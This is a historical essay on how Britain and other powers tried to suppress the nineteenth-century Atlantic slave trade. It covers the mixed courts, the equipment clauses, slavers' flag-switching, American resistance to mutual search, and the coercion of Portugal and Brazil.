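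The equator mattered because a captain could check his position against it, which made the rule easy to apply but also easy for traders to plan around. The Spanish treaty had used the same line until Spain's full ban took effect in 1820. A cruiser could not interfere with a Spanish slaver south of the equator unless the chase had begun north of it, so a master who loaded captives illegally in the north was safe once he had crossed unseen.

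Palmerston accepted that the Freetown court had followed "the strict letter of the Treaty", but thought the Rio court had made a mistake. Under the law of nations, he argued, a merchant's nationality depended on where he lived and did business. The ship's owner lived in Rio, so the ship was Brazilian whatever its flag, and Brazil had by then banned the trade on both sides of the equator. Brazil's government accepted the principle in 1835, and the Freetown judges later used it to condemn Portuguese-flagged ships as Spanish. This came too late for the captives on the *Maria da Gloria*, and Denman was so angry about the case that he spent years campaigning for stronger measures.

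### The equipment clause

The other large gap in the early treaties was that cruisers could not seize a ship on its way to collect captives. The Spanish treaty barred them from detaining any ship without captives "actually on board". A naval officer might find chains, a slave deck and enough water for hundreds of people, and still have to let the ship sail on to the coast. He could seize it only after the crew had loaded their captives, who then faced the voyage to court in its hold.

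Britain first closed a smaller gap by getting its three treaty partners to agree, in 1822 and 1823, that the courts could also condemn a ship if there was clear evidence that it had carried captives earlier in the voyage. A captain could no longer save his ship by putting the captives ashore before a cruiser arrived. Judges looked at papers, testimony and objects left on board, and sometimes relied on the smell that lingered in a hold where hundreds of people had been shut in.

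An equipment clause went further and let the navy seize a ship that was fitted out for slaving, even if it had never carried a captive. The Dutch agreed to one in 1823, which made little difference because few slavers used their flag. Spain accepted one in June 1835 after years of refusal, and Portugal in 1842. The Portuguese version appears in The Gazette, the British government's official journal. It lists ten signs of a slaver:

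- hatches with open gratings, which let air into the hold, where merchant ships usually had solid ones;
- more partitions in the hold or on deck than lawful trade needed;
- spare planks ready to lay as a second deck;
- shackles, bolts or handcuffs;
- more water than the crew could need;
- an unusual number of water casks;
- too many mess tubs;
- an oversized boiler, or more than one ordinary boiler;
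- far more rice, flour or maize than the crew would eat, unless the ship's manifest listed it as cargo;
- more matting than the crew needed.

Most of these items had innocent uses. A palm oil trader, for example, needed many casks too. The treaty let him carry them if he had a certificate from the customs house at his port of departure, stating that the ship's owners had given a financial guarantee that the casks were for lawful trade. Otherwise, any single item on the list was enough to condemn the ship, unless the owner could prove with "clear and incontestably satisfactory evidence" that he needed it for a legal voyage. Under the text in The Gazette, even an owner who won his case got no compensation if the navy had found a listed item.

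This was almost the reverse of the Spanish treaty of 1817, under which a captain who detained an innocent ship could owe heavy damages. The new rules made it much safer for a captain to act on suspicion. They must also have caught some honest traders, or at least delayed them and cost them money. Britain and its partners accepted this for the chance to stop a voyage before anyone had been forced aboard.

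Of the 61 ships that passed through the courts at Freetown in 1839, only 18 had captives aboard, according to the Mixed Courts at Sierra Leone. In all, the mixed courts condemned at least 225 ships without captives. The average slaver of the period carried about 400 people, so Martinez estimates that those ships could have carried about 90,000. But she cautions that nobody knows how many people the seizures saved, because African dealers could still sell their captives to the next ship that arrived.

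Spain's acceptance of the clause did not on its own reduce the total slave trade. Fewer slavers sailed under the Spanish flag afterwards, but use of the Portuguese flag rose sharply in the same years, and the trade as a whole was growing. Commander Henry Matson, who served on the coast at the time, told MPs that the trade fell a great deal after Spain accepted the clause. He may have been right about the stretch of coast he patrolled.

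Brazil had agreed to the mixed courts but refused to ratify an equipment clause. In 1839 the British judges at Rio and Freetown began to enforce the rule anyway, condemning Brazilian ships equipped for the slave trade under a new reading of the existing treaties. At Freetown no Brazilian judge took part in decisions between February 1837 and January 1842, so nobody on the bench was likely to object. At Rio the Brazilian judges did object, and the lottery settled many cases. Martinez, who is sympathetic to the courts, thinks the Brazilians probably had the better legal argument.

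### Crews, buyers and freed people

A mixed court could confiscate a trader's ship, but it could not punish him or his crew. Most crews were released. Some were sent to their own countries for trial, where courts usually acquitted them. In 1841 the commissioners at Freetown asked for permission to hold crews until their governments could collect them, and Palmerston replied that there was no legal authority for it. The commissioners complained that the released sailors were "thrown loose on the coast" and joined other slavers short of men. Hoyt's *Republicano*, the condemned brig he had bought for £160, was reportedly going to carry the officers and seamen of captured ships back to Havana.

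The Portuguese treaty of 1842 was meant to address this by requiring the courts to hand crews over to their own governments for punishment. It also made owners and investors liable unless they could prove they had taken no part. But those governments still controlled the trials. The change may also have done some harm, since a sailor on a ship with no nationality had no government to prosecute him.

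The mixed courts had no power over the planters who bought captives once a slaver had landed them in Cuba or Brazil. Havana's port officials cleared ships to sail even when they were plainly fitted out for slaving. In 1836, more than fifteen years after Spain's ban took effect, a Havana newspaper advertised newly imported Africans. The British judges in the city could do little except report what they saw to London, which passed the names of departing slavers on to Freetown.

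David Turnbull, a former British consul in Havana, wanted the courts to free anyone they found on a plantation unless the owner could prove that the person had not been imported illegally. The equipment clause already required people with suspicious goods to prove their innocence, and Turnbull's plan would have applied the same principle on land. It would also have let a half-British court inspect the estates of the richest men in Cuba, so Spain was never likely to agree. Local hostility to the courts was already strong. At Rio, opponents threatened to murder a man who had represented British captors in court, and he gave up the work.

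William Smith, one of the two men who had released the *Maria da Gloria*, told a parliamentary committee in 1848 that the whole effort was a failure, "because the demand for slaves will always create a supply". Palmerston disagreed, since he thought Spain and Brazil could end the trade if they honestly enforced their own laws on land, and Martinez argues that events later proved him right. Either way, the trade was most vulnerable where slaves were sold, and the treaties gave Britain no power there.

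The Spanish treaty required each government to guarantee the liberty of the freed people it received from the mixed courts, but a captive's future depended heavily on which port the prize crew reached. At Freetown, most found work as labourers, and the court hired a few as messengers and clerks. They had a reasonable chance of staying free as long as they remained near the colony, although few got home to their families.

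About one in six of the people freed by the three main courts gained their freedom at Havana or Rio. Officials called them *emancipados*. They were legally free, but local authorities kept them in one apprenticeship after another. The Brazilian government hired many of them out and used others itself. Palmerston called the *emancipados* "virtually slaves". At Havana, one freed African woman was apprenticed to a family that treated her as a slave and sent her to a sugar plantation. When her daughter, also legally free, was in danger of being sold, the mother hid her with friends, who took the girl to the British consulate. The authorities imprisoned the mother and the friends for refusing to say where the girl was. Mother and daughter got their certificates of freedom only after the consul, Turnbull, intervened.

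Britain later arranged to move some *emancipados* from Havana to Jamaica, where its own officials could protect them. British planters in the West Indies were short of labour by then, and critics in Cuba and Brazil concluded that Britain had wanted the labour all along.

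## How slave traders changed flags, and how the American flag was closed to them

A merchant ship on the high seas was subject only to the country whose flag it flew, so a British captain who met a suspected slaver had to work out its nationality before he knew whether he could board it and which treaty applied. Between 1835 and 1839, for example, a Spanish ship with shackles and a slave deck could be confiscated even if it carried no captives, but a Portuguese one could not. Slave traders knew the treaties well and chose their flags accordingly.

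### Two flags and a sham sale

Many slavers carried several flags, with a set of papers for each. Martinez gives the example of a ship with French and Portuguese flags. If a French warship appeared, the master raised the Portuguese flag, because no treaty let the French search Portuguese ships. If he saw a British or Portuguese cruiser, he raised the French one. The law of nations forbade this, but a naval captain had to board the ship to prove it.

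Slave traders could easily get papers in Havana. The Portuguese consul there issued them to slave ships until Britain complained and Lisbon revoked his authority. The American consul, Nicholas Trist, handed out blank clearance papers that slavers used, whether or not he knew what they were for.

American papers were especially useful on the voyage out to Africa. British officers had no right to search a genuine American ship, and for many years American law did not let American officers seize one that was fitted out for slaving but carried no captives, so a ship could sail past both navies with its slaving equipment on board. Once it reached the African coast and no British cruiser was near, its American master "sold" it to a Spaniard, who raised the Spanish flag and loaded the captives. The British navy could then seize the ship if it caught it, but the American navy could not.

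The sale also protected the Americans involved. The United States had declared slave trading piracy, punishable by death, in 1820, so the Americans wanted to be rid of the ship before any captives came aboard. An American attorney general later advised that selling a ship to a slave trader for delivery on the African coast did not count as aiding the slave trade.

The *Illinois*, of Gloucester, Massachusetts, shows how quickly a ship could change flags. A British officer boarded it at Whydah, in what is now Benin, saw American papers and left it alone. Three days later it sailed under Spanish colours with captives aboard. The next morning it met another British warship and raised the American flag again. The British had no right to stop it, but the captain of the *Illinois* expected them to try and ran the ship aground with the captives still aboard. In another case, British officers boarded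 a ship with an American flag and papers, and the people in charge of the ship complained to Washington. Soon afterwards, a cruiser caught the same ship under the Spanish flag with 430 captives.

### Courts that looked past the flag

The courts responded by considering who owned a ship and what it did, and by giving less weight to its papers. They applied the residence test that Palmerston had set out after the *Maria da Gloria* case. Under British admiralty law, they also considered a ship's course of trade, meaning the ports it regularly sailed between. If a merchant living in Havana owned a ship that ran between Cuba and Africa, the mixed court at Freetown could treat it as Spanish whatever flag it flew.

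This let the court apply the equipment clause to ships that had taken Portuguese papers to avoid it. In 1838 the court condemned the *Opposição* as Spanish because of where its owner lived, and the *Sirse* because of its course of trade. The judges had no doubt that the *Sirse* was fitted out for slaving, but wrote that this "could only avail in the case of a Spanish vessel". At the end of 1841 they reported that they had condemned as Spanish six more ships with Portuguese flags and papers.

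They did the same to some ships flying the American flag, and the American government hardly objected. In 1839 British officers brought two of these ships, the *Eagle* and the *Clara*, into New York. The American attorney general concluded that they were really Spanish, so the government declined to deal with them. The Freetown court then condemned both.

The ownership test worked only after somebody had boarded the ship and read its papers or questioned its crew. It also did not cover ships that really belonged to Americans living in the United States. For those ships, Britain needed American help or permission.

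### What the voyage data show

Martinez used the slave trade database to chart where known slaving voyages from 1815 to 1865 were registered. The table shows the main changes in law alongside changes in the use of each flag.

| Flag | Change in law | Use by slavers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| French | Mutual search with Britain, 1831 | Insignificant, even after France withdrew from mutual search in 1845 |
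| Spanish | Equipment clause, 1835 | Fell noticeably |
| Portuguese | British seizures under an Act of 1839, then a new treaty in 1842 | Rose sharply after 1835, fell after 1839 |
| American | Mutual search with Britain, 1862 | Traders stopped using it |

Portuguese-flag voyages rose just as Spanish-flag voyages fell, which may partly reflect traders switching flags. But much of the growing trade went to Brazil, where Portuguese papers had long been common, so some of the new Portuguese-flag voyages would probably have taken place even if Spain had never signed. Martinez says only that the two trends are correlated.

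The court cases are the stronger evidence, because judges found that particular ships with Portuguese papers were actually Spanish. Slavers also left one flag after another soon after each lost its protection, which is hard to attribute to chance. Some traders certainly switched flags, but these data don't show how many did, or how many others gave up the trade. The flag is unknown for many voyages, and the chart gives each voyage one nationality even if the ship used three.

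That last problem may explain a disagreement about how much of the slave trade used the American flag. Nineteenth-century estimates put the share at half by 1850. Martinez finds that the flag was not dominant between 1830 and 1850 and thinks such claims are somewhat exaggerated. But a ship that sailed out as American and returned as something else might not be counted as American in her data, and she acknowledges that nobody knows how often slavers used the flag on the way to Africa.

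As more flags became risky, traders in these years preferred to fly none. In the first half of 1848 the British vice admiralty court at St Helena heard 33 cases, and 14 of the ships had no papers. A ship without a flag had no legal protection, and any navy could board it, but its crew escaped trial at home. The owner could replace a lost ship out of the profits of a successful voyage.

### France leaves, and little changes

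France and the United States were the two naval powers that Britain could neither pay nor pressure into joining the mixed courts. In 1831 France agreed that British and French warships could search each other's merchant ships in certain waters, on condition that each country's own courts tried its ships. After that, slavers flying the French flag had to fear the British navy as well as the French, and most traders stopped using the flag.

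In December 1841 France signed a wider treaty with Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia that let each search the others' merchant ships in the Atlantic and Indian Oceans. Lewis Cass, the American minister in Paris, protested publicly that this would create an international right of search. King Louis-Philippe never ratified it. Opposition in France then forced the government to abandon the 1831 arrangement as well, and in 1845 it promised to station its own warships off Africa instead. France began with 26 warships there and had cut them to 12 by 1849.

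Slavers did not go back to the French flag. French authorities had already stopped the import of captives into their Caribbean colonies, and a French court in Guadeloupe had sentenced slave traders as early as 1830. Palmerston told Parliament that France was enforcing the ban effectively on its own ships. A foreign right of search mattered much less when the flag state was willing to enforce the ban itself.

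### The United States refuses

The United States had gone to war with Britain in 1812 partly because British captains stopped American ships and forced sailors off them. When Britain proposed mutual search and mixed courts, John Quincy Adams, the secretary of state, replied in 1820 that the Constitution did not allow it. A court with foreign judges could take an American's property with no appeal to the Supreme Court, and Congress could not impeach the judges. President James Monroe later told the Senate that a right of search in peacetime was "repugnant to the feelings of the nation".

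Adams got around his own objection by proposing that both countries declare slave trading to be piracy. Any navy could stop a pirate, so they could then search each other's ships for slave trading without conceding anything new. Each country's courts would try its own people. Britain and the United States signed a treaty on these terms in 1824. The Senate then excluded American waters from the right of search and removed a clause covering citizens who chartered ships from a third country. Britain refused to accept the treaty unless it covered American waters.

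Ten years later Britain offered to accept the treaty as the Senate had amended it, and the United States refused that too. The British minister in Washington had reported in December 1833 that the American government was afraid of "alarming the Southern States". By then slavery was probably a larger obstacle than sovereignty, though sovereignty was a real concern.

Officers on the African coast tried to solve the problem themselves. On 11 March 1840 Commander William Tucker of HMS *Wolverene* and Lieutenant John Paine of USS *Grampus* agreed to cruise together. Paine would hand Tucker any slaver he caught that a British treaty covered, and Tucker would hand Paine any he caught under the American flag. A year later Tucker wrote that American warships never stayed long enough, but that their presence had stopped many slavers from raising the American flag.

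Washington disavowed the agreement in 1841. Its minister in London, Andrew Stevenson, argued that Britain had no right to stop an American ship, even one full of captives. The British foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, replied that a British slave trader could not gain immunity by flying a flag he had no right to use. Aberdeen claimed only a right of visit, to check whether a ship was really American, and not a right of search. But an officer usually had to board a ship to find out, and if its papers were good, he had stopped an American ship in peacetime. In December 1841 London ordered its officers to leave American ships alone, with or without captives, and to board only if they had reason to think the flag was false. They had to report every such boarding immediately.

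### Eighty guns off Africa

In the Webster–Ashburton Treaty of 1842, which also settled a boundary dispute, the two governments set this argument aside without resolving it. Each promised to keep a squadron of at least 80 guns off Africa to enforce its own laws. The treaty gave neither side a right of search and created no court.

The United States often failed to meet even this promise. Between 1843 and 1850 its Africa Squadron reached 80 guns in only four of eight years, and in 1848 it had two ships. Its supply depot was in the Cape Verde islands, about 4,600 kilometres from the nearest of the slaving centres further south and east, so ships spent much of their time travelling. In 1859 the navy moved the depot to Luanda in Angola. The squadron made 20 captures between 1844 and 1858 and another 16 between April 1859 and June 1861, although the revival of the Cuban trade also gave it more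 slavers to catch. Ships named *Triton* and *Falmouth* each appear twice in the list of captures, 10 and 13 months apart. If these were the same two ships, they soon returned to the trade despite losing the first case.

Across all its stations, the US Navy brought 103 slavers before American courts between 1837 and 1862. Prosecutors charged more than a hundred people, but few were convicted. Only one, Nathaniel Gordon, captain of the *Erie*, was executed, by hanging in New York in February 1862. Before then, the death penalty had given traders a reason to change flags before loading, even though those who were caught faced little risk of execution.

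British officials disagreed about how much the American refusal mattered. Commodore Charles Hotham, who had commanded the British squadron off West Africa, considered it a serious weakness. Palmerston, who cared more about honest enforcement by Spain and Brazil, thought the trade could be reduced to a very low level without American help.

### The Cuban trade comes back

For a while, events in Cuba seemed to prove Palmerston right. A new Spanish governor began enforcing the law in the early 1840s, and Havana's open slave markets closed. Spain passed a stricter penal law in 1845. In January 1847 the British judges at Havana reported that no slave ships were arriving or leaving, and the cost of a captive had risen so far that British officials there thought the trade no longer paid. By 1851 imports of captives into Cuba were at a record low, although the American flag had been available to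 traders throughout.

Then the price of sugar rose, and planters were willing to pay the higher price for captives. Officials in Cuba also relaxed their enforcement. From the mid-1850s the trade grew again, mostly in ships that flew the American flag or no flag.

Britain had sent warships into Brazilian ports, but it did not do the same in Cuba because it feared that a clash would give the United States an excuse to annex the island. British merchants, who wanted the seas kept open, had also become more sympathetic to American complaints about searches. By 1860 Britain was doing very little to stop the Cuban slave trade.

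The American position in these years was hard to defend. In 1859 Cass, now secretary of state, conceded that flying the American flag did not by itself protect a ship, and that his government was unlikely to complain about an honest mistake by a boarding party. He still refused mutual search, and he turned down a British proposal for joint patrols off Cuba and an invitation to an international conference on the trade in 1860. That spring the United States sent its own warships to Cuba, where they reportedly searched suspected Spanish and French slavers, although it had no treaty with either country that allowed this. President James Buchanan complained in May that Cuba and Puerto Rico were the only places in the civilised world that still tolerated the trade.

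### A treaty with a false history

The Civil War changed what Washington wanted from Britain, because the North feared that Britain would recognise or help the seceded Southern states to get cotton. In November 1861 an American warship took two Southern envoys off a British mail steamer, the *Trent*, and the two countries came close to war before Washington released them. According to EBSCO's analysis of the treaty, Lord Lyons, the British minister in Washington, saw the end of that dispute as a good time to propose mutual search.

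William Seward, Lincoln's secretary of state, agreed in March 1862 but asked that the draft look like an American idea, so the British helped invent a diplomatic correspondence in which the United States proposed it. Seward and Lyons signed the treaty on 7 April. The Senate approved it unanimously on 25 April, when the senators most likely to have objected, those from the seceded states, were gone.

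Lyons thought Seward wanted the treaty to protect Lincoln with his own party in case Lincoln later had to offer the South concessions to restore the Union. *Enter Mr. Lindsay*, a chapter of E. D. Adams's history of Britain and the Civil War, argues that Lyons misread him and that Seward was mainly thinking of opinion abroad. Martinez adds that Lincoln's government regarded the trade as a moral issue. That view was no doubt sincere, but abolitionists had made the moral case for decades, and it took the danger of British intervention to get the treaty signed within weeks.

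The treaty gave each navy a right of search in limited waters off Africa and Cuba, and it covered ships fitted out for slaving. It also created mixed courts in New York, Sierra Leone and Cape Town on the familiar design, with judges from both countries and a tie-breaker chosen by lot, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Mixed Slave-Trade Courts, 1862-1870*. John Quincy Adams had called almost the same arrangement unconstitutional in 1820, and the Constitution had not changed on the point since, but no senator voted against the treaty.

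In the eight years before the two governments abolished the courts in 1870, the judges drew their salaries but did not hear a single case.

### Was the American treaty enough?

Martinez argues from Brazil's case that American participation was not necessary to end the slave trade, and from Cuba's that it was probably sufficient. The first claim is easier to accept, because Brazil shut down its own trade under British pressure after 1850, and the United States did not agree to mutual search until 1862.

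She argues that the treaty took away the last flag that protected Cuba's slave traders on the voyage out, and that Cuban officials began to enforce the law more actively because they could see that the trade was ending. The timing fits her argument, since by the late 1860s ships were landing only a few hundred captives a year in all of the Americas. The abolitionist Lord Brougham called the treaty in many respects the most important event in his sixty years of campaigning against the trade.

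But several other things changed at the same time. Sugar prices fell, which lowered the value of slaves. Attitudes in Cuba were changing, and the American Civil War made people in Cuba doubt that slavery itself would last. American captains had also seen from Gordon's execution, two months before the treaty, that the death penalty could be used. Martinez acknowledges that the changes in Cuba played a significant part.

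Martinez takes the courts' lack of cases as a sign of success, because no slaver would risk the American flag once British cruisers could search ships flying it. The Federal Judicial Center points instead to the decline of the trade and the abolition of slavery in the United States. American abolition cannot explain much by itself, since the remaining traffic went to Cuba. But the lack of cases does not show whether the threat of the courts scared traders away or the traders had already lost their customers.

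The best evidence against calling the treaty "sufficient" comes from Cuba in the 1840s. Slave imports fell to a record low while slavers could still use the American flag, then recovered when sugar prices rose and local officials stopped trying to suppress the trade. So the treaty probably needed officials in Cuba to act, or buyers to lose interest, and in the 1860s both happened. It is safer to say that the treaty closed the last large gap at sea, which made it easier and more worthwhile for Cuba to enforce its own law. Nobody can tell from a single case whether the trade would have ended without the treaty, though Martinez thinks Cuban action on shore might eventually have been enough.

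### What survives in the law of the sea

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea includes part of what Britain wanted. Under Article 110, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is engaged in the slave trade or has no nationality. The other grounds are piracy, certain unauthorised broadcasting, and suspicion that a ship under a foreign flag, or one that refuses to show its flag, really has the same nationality as the warship. The officers check the papers first and may search further only if they are still suspicious. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is owed compensation for any loss.

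Article 92 of the convention also covers the old trick of carrying two flags. A ship that sails under the flags of two or more states and uses whichever is convenient cannot claim any of those nationalities against other countries, which may treat it as stateless.

France and the United States won the argument about trials. Any state may seize a pirate ship and try its crew, but Article 110 does not let a warship do the same to a foreign slaver. Each state must punish slave trading on ships that fly its own flag. Governments still disagree about what they may do after boarding a stateless ship.

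Article 110 does not list prohibited cargo in general as a ground for boarding. A warship that suspects a foreign ship of carrying embargoed computer chips needs the flag state's consent or other legal authority, such as a separate treaty or a Security Council resolution, to board it.

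## Force against weaker states: Portugal, Brazil and the African coast

Britain argued with the United States about the right of search for more than forty years but did not try to impose it by force. It did use force against Portugal, Brazil and the rulers of the West African coast, none of whom could fight the Royal Navy. It seized Portuguese and Brazilian ships without their governments' consent, sent warships into Brazilian harbours and burned traders' buildings in Africa. British lawyers then had to justify these actions, and sometimes disagreed about their legality.

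### Portugal and the Act of 1839

In December 1836 Portugal's prime minister, Sá da Bandeira, banned the export of slaves from all Portuguese territory. Marques (1995), in *Resistência ou adesão à «causa da humanidade»*, a study of the Portuguese press and parliament, found that most newspapers received the decree calmly, apparently because several did not expect the government to enforce it. The governor of Angola refused to enforce it. By then many slavers were sailing under the Portuguese flag. The Earl of Minto, who ran the Admiralty, complained in the House of Lords that Portugal had sent a new governor to São Tomé aboard a ship fitted out for slaving.

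British diplomats spent nearly four years seeking a stronger treaty. Portugal wanted a British guarantee for Portuguese colonies in Africa against any unrest that abolition might cause. It also wanted custody of the Africans taken off its ships, and a treaty that would lapse after eight or ten years. Britain refused all three, according to Hansard's *Portuguese Slave Trade*. Palmerston suspected that Portuguese officials would re-enslave the captives and that the trade would resume when the treaty expired. Hansard's *Slave Trade Portugal* records him telling the Commons that Portugal would not even call slave trading a "piratical offence", because it found the term insulting. Marques sides with historians who think Sá was mainly trying to keep the trade going for a few more years.

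Palmerston then decided that Britain already had the treaty it needed. The 1817 treaty let Portuguese ships carry captives only between Portuguese possessions south of the equator. Portugal had owned no American colonies since Brazil's independence, so he argued that every transatlantic slaving voyage under its flag broke the treaty, and that Britain could enforce the treaty by any means necessary. His case that Portugal was in breach was strong, and even his opponents in the Lords accepted that Portugal had a duty to end the trade. His case for enforcement was much weaker, because the treaty assigned enforcement to mixed courts and he wanted to use British courts instead. He knew that Portugal might treat this as an attack. If it declared war, he wrote privately to the British envoy in Lisbon, "so much the better", since several Portuguese colonies "would suit us remarkably well".

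The Commons passed his bill without debate, but the Lords rejected it by 38 votes to 32. The Duke of Wellington, who led the opposition, thought that acts of war were a matter for the Crown, which should first put its whole case before Parliament and the world. He also thought that an Act would be harder to withdraw than a diplomatic demand, so neither country could easily back down, and that it would let British officers stop ships of any nation on suspicion. He did not defend Portugal. Minto answered that without an Act, officers who seized Portuguese ships could face lawsuits in British courts. The prime minister, Viscount Melbourne, said the bill was a way to avoid declaring war.

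To meet the constitutional objection, the government had the Crown order the navy to seize Portuguese slavers before Parliament considered a second bill, which would protect the officers who obeyed. Wellington still called it "a breach of the law of nations", according to Hansard's *Suppression of the Slave Trade*, and reminded the Lords that *Le Louis* had ruled searching foreign ships illegal in peacetime. He preferred an open threat of war, which he expected to succeed "by return of post". He and seven other peers signed a protest warning that foreign powers might retaliate, but the bill passed.

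The Act became law on 24 August 1839. Under the text in *Legislation on the slave trade*, British admiralty courts could condemn Portuguese slavers caught on either side of the equator, using the same ten signs of slaving equipment that Portugal accepted by treaty three years later. They could also condemn a slaver that failed to prove its right to any country's flag. Nobody could sue in a British court over the seizure of a ship that had captives or slaving equipment on board. In *Le Louis*, a British judge had protected foreign owners by applying international law against his own navy. Although Parliament could not change international law, it could stop British judges from enforcing it, which left the owners with little except their own government's protests.

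### Why Portugal signed

Portugal called the Act "a gross usurpation of power" but did not go to war. Marques describes people swearing eternal hatred of the English and offering to burn their British clothes in the public square. *O Nacional*, the most important newspaper of the time, had praised Britain's campaign in 1835. By 1839 it was urging its readers to arm ships and sink British ones, and it argued that the slave trade saved African prisoners of war from death. Marques dates the newspaper's change of view to 1837, before the Act, but the Act helped people present the defence of the slave trade as patriotism.

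Over the next three years the navy seized or sank dozens of ships under the Portuguese flag. After Sá's party lost power in Lisbon and a new government in London replaced Palmerston with Aberdeen, the two countries signed a new treaty on 3 July 1842. The prime minister, Robert Peel, told MPs that Portugal had agreed to declare the trade piracy, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 08 August 1842 vol 65 c1176*. In return, after Portugal's ratification had arrived, UK Parliament's *5° & 6° Victoriae, cap. CXIV* of 12 August repealed the part of the 1839 Act that dealt with Portuguese ships. Portugal began to prosecute some slavers and sent its own warships after others.

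Marques reads the treaty as a victory for the Portuguese politicians who wanted to end the trade, whether from conviction or as a political tactic, over those who did not. British force made the second group's policy harder to maintain, but Britain still needed a government in Lisbon willing to sign. Portugal also had fairly little to lose. As Palmerston pointed out, it had no colonies that needed to import slaves, and many of the ships under its flag belonged to Spaniards and other foreigners. Brazil bought most of the captives those ships carried, and its plantations depended on them.

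### Brazil and the piracy argument

Britain made its recognition of Brazil's independence conditional on a treaty against the slave trade, which the two countries signed in November 1826. The treaty made slave trading by Brazilians illegal from 1830, when both countries would begin treating it as piracy. In November 1831 Brazil passed its own law, which declared that anyone imported as a slave from then on was free. Traffickers landed an estimated 718,000 more Africans in Brazil over the next twenty years, according to Graden's *Slave resistance and the abolition of the trans-Atlantic slave trade to Brazil*.

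The Brazilian treaty took its right of search and its mixed courts from the Portuguese treaty of 1817, which allowed them to continue for only fifteen years after abolition. Brazil said they expired on 13 March 1845 and refused to renew them, promising to suppress the trade through its own laws. Martinez thinks Brazil was probably right about the date. Britain now had no agreed right to search Brazilian ships and no mixed court to try them.

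Aberdeen had disapproved of Palmerston's methods, but he now wanted a legal basis for something very similar, and he found it in the piracy clause. Any country may seize pirates and try them in its own courts, and Brazil had agreed that its slavers would count as pirates. Britain could therefore try them without a right of search or a mixed court, and in August 1845 Parliament passed the Aberdeen Act to allow this.

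Some MPs doubted the argument because Brazil had never passed a law making slave trading piracy, and under its constitution the government could not create a crime by itself. Peel replied that Brazil's acknowledgement in the treaty was enough. But *Le Louis* had held that slavers were not pirates under the law of nations. The United States had called its own slavers pirates since 1820, and Britain had never claimed that this let British courts try them. Brazil, unlike the United States, had made its promise to Britain in a treaty, but the promise could simply mean that Brazil would punish its own subjects severely.

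The government's lawyers were not sure either. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012), an article about the Brazilian campaign, notes that Aberdeen expected them to give "such an opinion as we desire". They did, but after the bill had passed they indicated that they had little confidence in it.

### More captures and more captives

Brazilian ships made up 19 of the 33 cases before the British court at St Helena in the first half of 1848. But the trade was also growing. Graden writes that more captives landed in Brazil in 1848 than in any other year there, or in any year elsewhere in the Americas.

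British shoppers were partly responsible for the slave trade. In August 1846 Parliament cut the duty on foreign sugar from 63 to 21 shillings per hundredweight (about 51 kilograms), while the duty on colonial sugar was 14. *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* (Absell, 2025) describes the debate. Lord George Bentinck warned that the change would stimulate the slave trade. Some of the Act's supporters accepted this in exchange for cheaper food for British workers, and others said that continental Europe would buy the sugar anyway. Peel was among those who believed free labour would outcompete slave labour in an open market. The Act passed by 265 votes to 135.

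Absell estimates that 57 per cent of the resulting gain to British consumers came from trade with Brazil and Cuba. He does not measure the effect on the slave trade, but thinks it realistic that the Act boosted slave plantations in both countries. By his figures, Brazilian exporters received only about an eighth of the tariff cut as higher prices, so the main attraction for them was probably access to a much larger market. The abolitionist Thomas Fowell Buxton quoted a customs-house saying that nobody could suppress smuggling when the profit was above 30 per cent.

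Sugar was one cause of the boom. Graden thinks another was that traders expected the British navy to close the trade for good, so they hurried to land as many captives as they could. If so, the prospect of enforcement increased the traffic in the short term.

### The harbour attacks of 1850

Palmerston, who had returned to the Foreign Office in 1846, stepped up operations off Brazil in 1849, using warships that had been blockading Buenos Aires and regular reports from a well-placed informer. By June 1850 British ships were pursuing slavers into Brazilian harbours and sending parties ashore, and at Paranaguá a warship and a Brazilian fort fired on each other. The piracy argument might justify a seizure on the high seas, but it was little help in a harbour, which is a country's own territory.

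On 8 July most members of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies supported strong resistance to Britain. Three days later the Council of State met under Emperor Pedro II and decided against it, because a long conflict would paralyse trade and cut the government's revenue. It might also encourage slaves to revolt and upset a political order that had only recently become stable. Brazil expected to fight Argentina soon and did not want Britain as an enemy as well. The foreign minister, Paulino José Soares de Sousa, told the deputies that the rest of the civilised world now opposed the trade, and asked, "can we resist the torrent?"

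Britain was partly bluffing. The fight at Paranaguá had alarmed its naval officers, and its merchants did too much business with Brazil for the British government to want a war. But Brazil could not be certain of that, and it had far more to lose from a war.

In September 1850 Brazil passed a new law against the trade, named after the justice minister, Eusébio de Queiroz, and this time the government enforced it. Imports fell from more than 30,000 captives in 1850 to 5,000 in 1851 and none in 1853. In April 1852 Britain told Brazil it was withdrawing its warships from Brazilian waters, on condition that the trade did not resume. Britain kept the Aberdeen Act in force until 1869.

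### What ended the Brazilian trade

Historians still disagree about how much Britain was responsible for ending the Brazilian slave trade. Leslie Bethell argued in 1970 that British pressure ended it. Needell's *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850* (2001) agrees that British pressure was central but gives more credit to Brazil's political leaders. Graden emphasises the fear of slave revolts. Other explanations are that Brazilian public opinion changed, or that planters had bought so many captives by 1849 that they could stop buying. Each explanation should have left a different pattern in the import figures.

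| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Naval coercion | Imports stay high until the harbour attacks, then collapse | This fits, although seizures after 1839 had reduced the trade only for a time |
| A stronger Brazilian state | A ban fails in 1831, works in 1850 and lasts after the warships leave | This fits, but the same party was in office in 1849, when imports were near their peak |
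| Public opinion | Imports decline gradually as opinion changes | Imports reached a record in 1848 and fell abruptly after 1850 |
| Fear of revolt | Planters buy fewer captives after revolts and plots | Imports rose in the years after the largest revolt, in 1835 |
| A glutted market | Planters stop buying for a few years, then start again | Imports never recovered |

The evidence against a glut is strong. Traders landed more than 30,000 people in the year of the law, so planters were still buying. Plantation conditions were harsh and traders had brought far more men than women, so Brazil's enslaved population could not maintain its numbers. Planters who had bought too many captives in 1848 would soon have wanted more.

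Fear of revolt is harder to dismiss. In January 1835 about 600 African slaves and freedmen, many of them Muslims, fought police and soldiers in the streets of Salvador for three hours. That May the provincial assembly asked the national parliament to stop the slave trade. In 1848 police in the southern town of Pelotas arrested 300 people over a planned uprising, and a secret committee in Rio de Janeiro province reported a plot to poison slave owners. Needell objects that planters who bought Africans so eagerly cannot have been very frightened of them. Graden answers that the planters had no other workers and cared more about immediate profit than about future danger.

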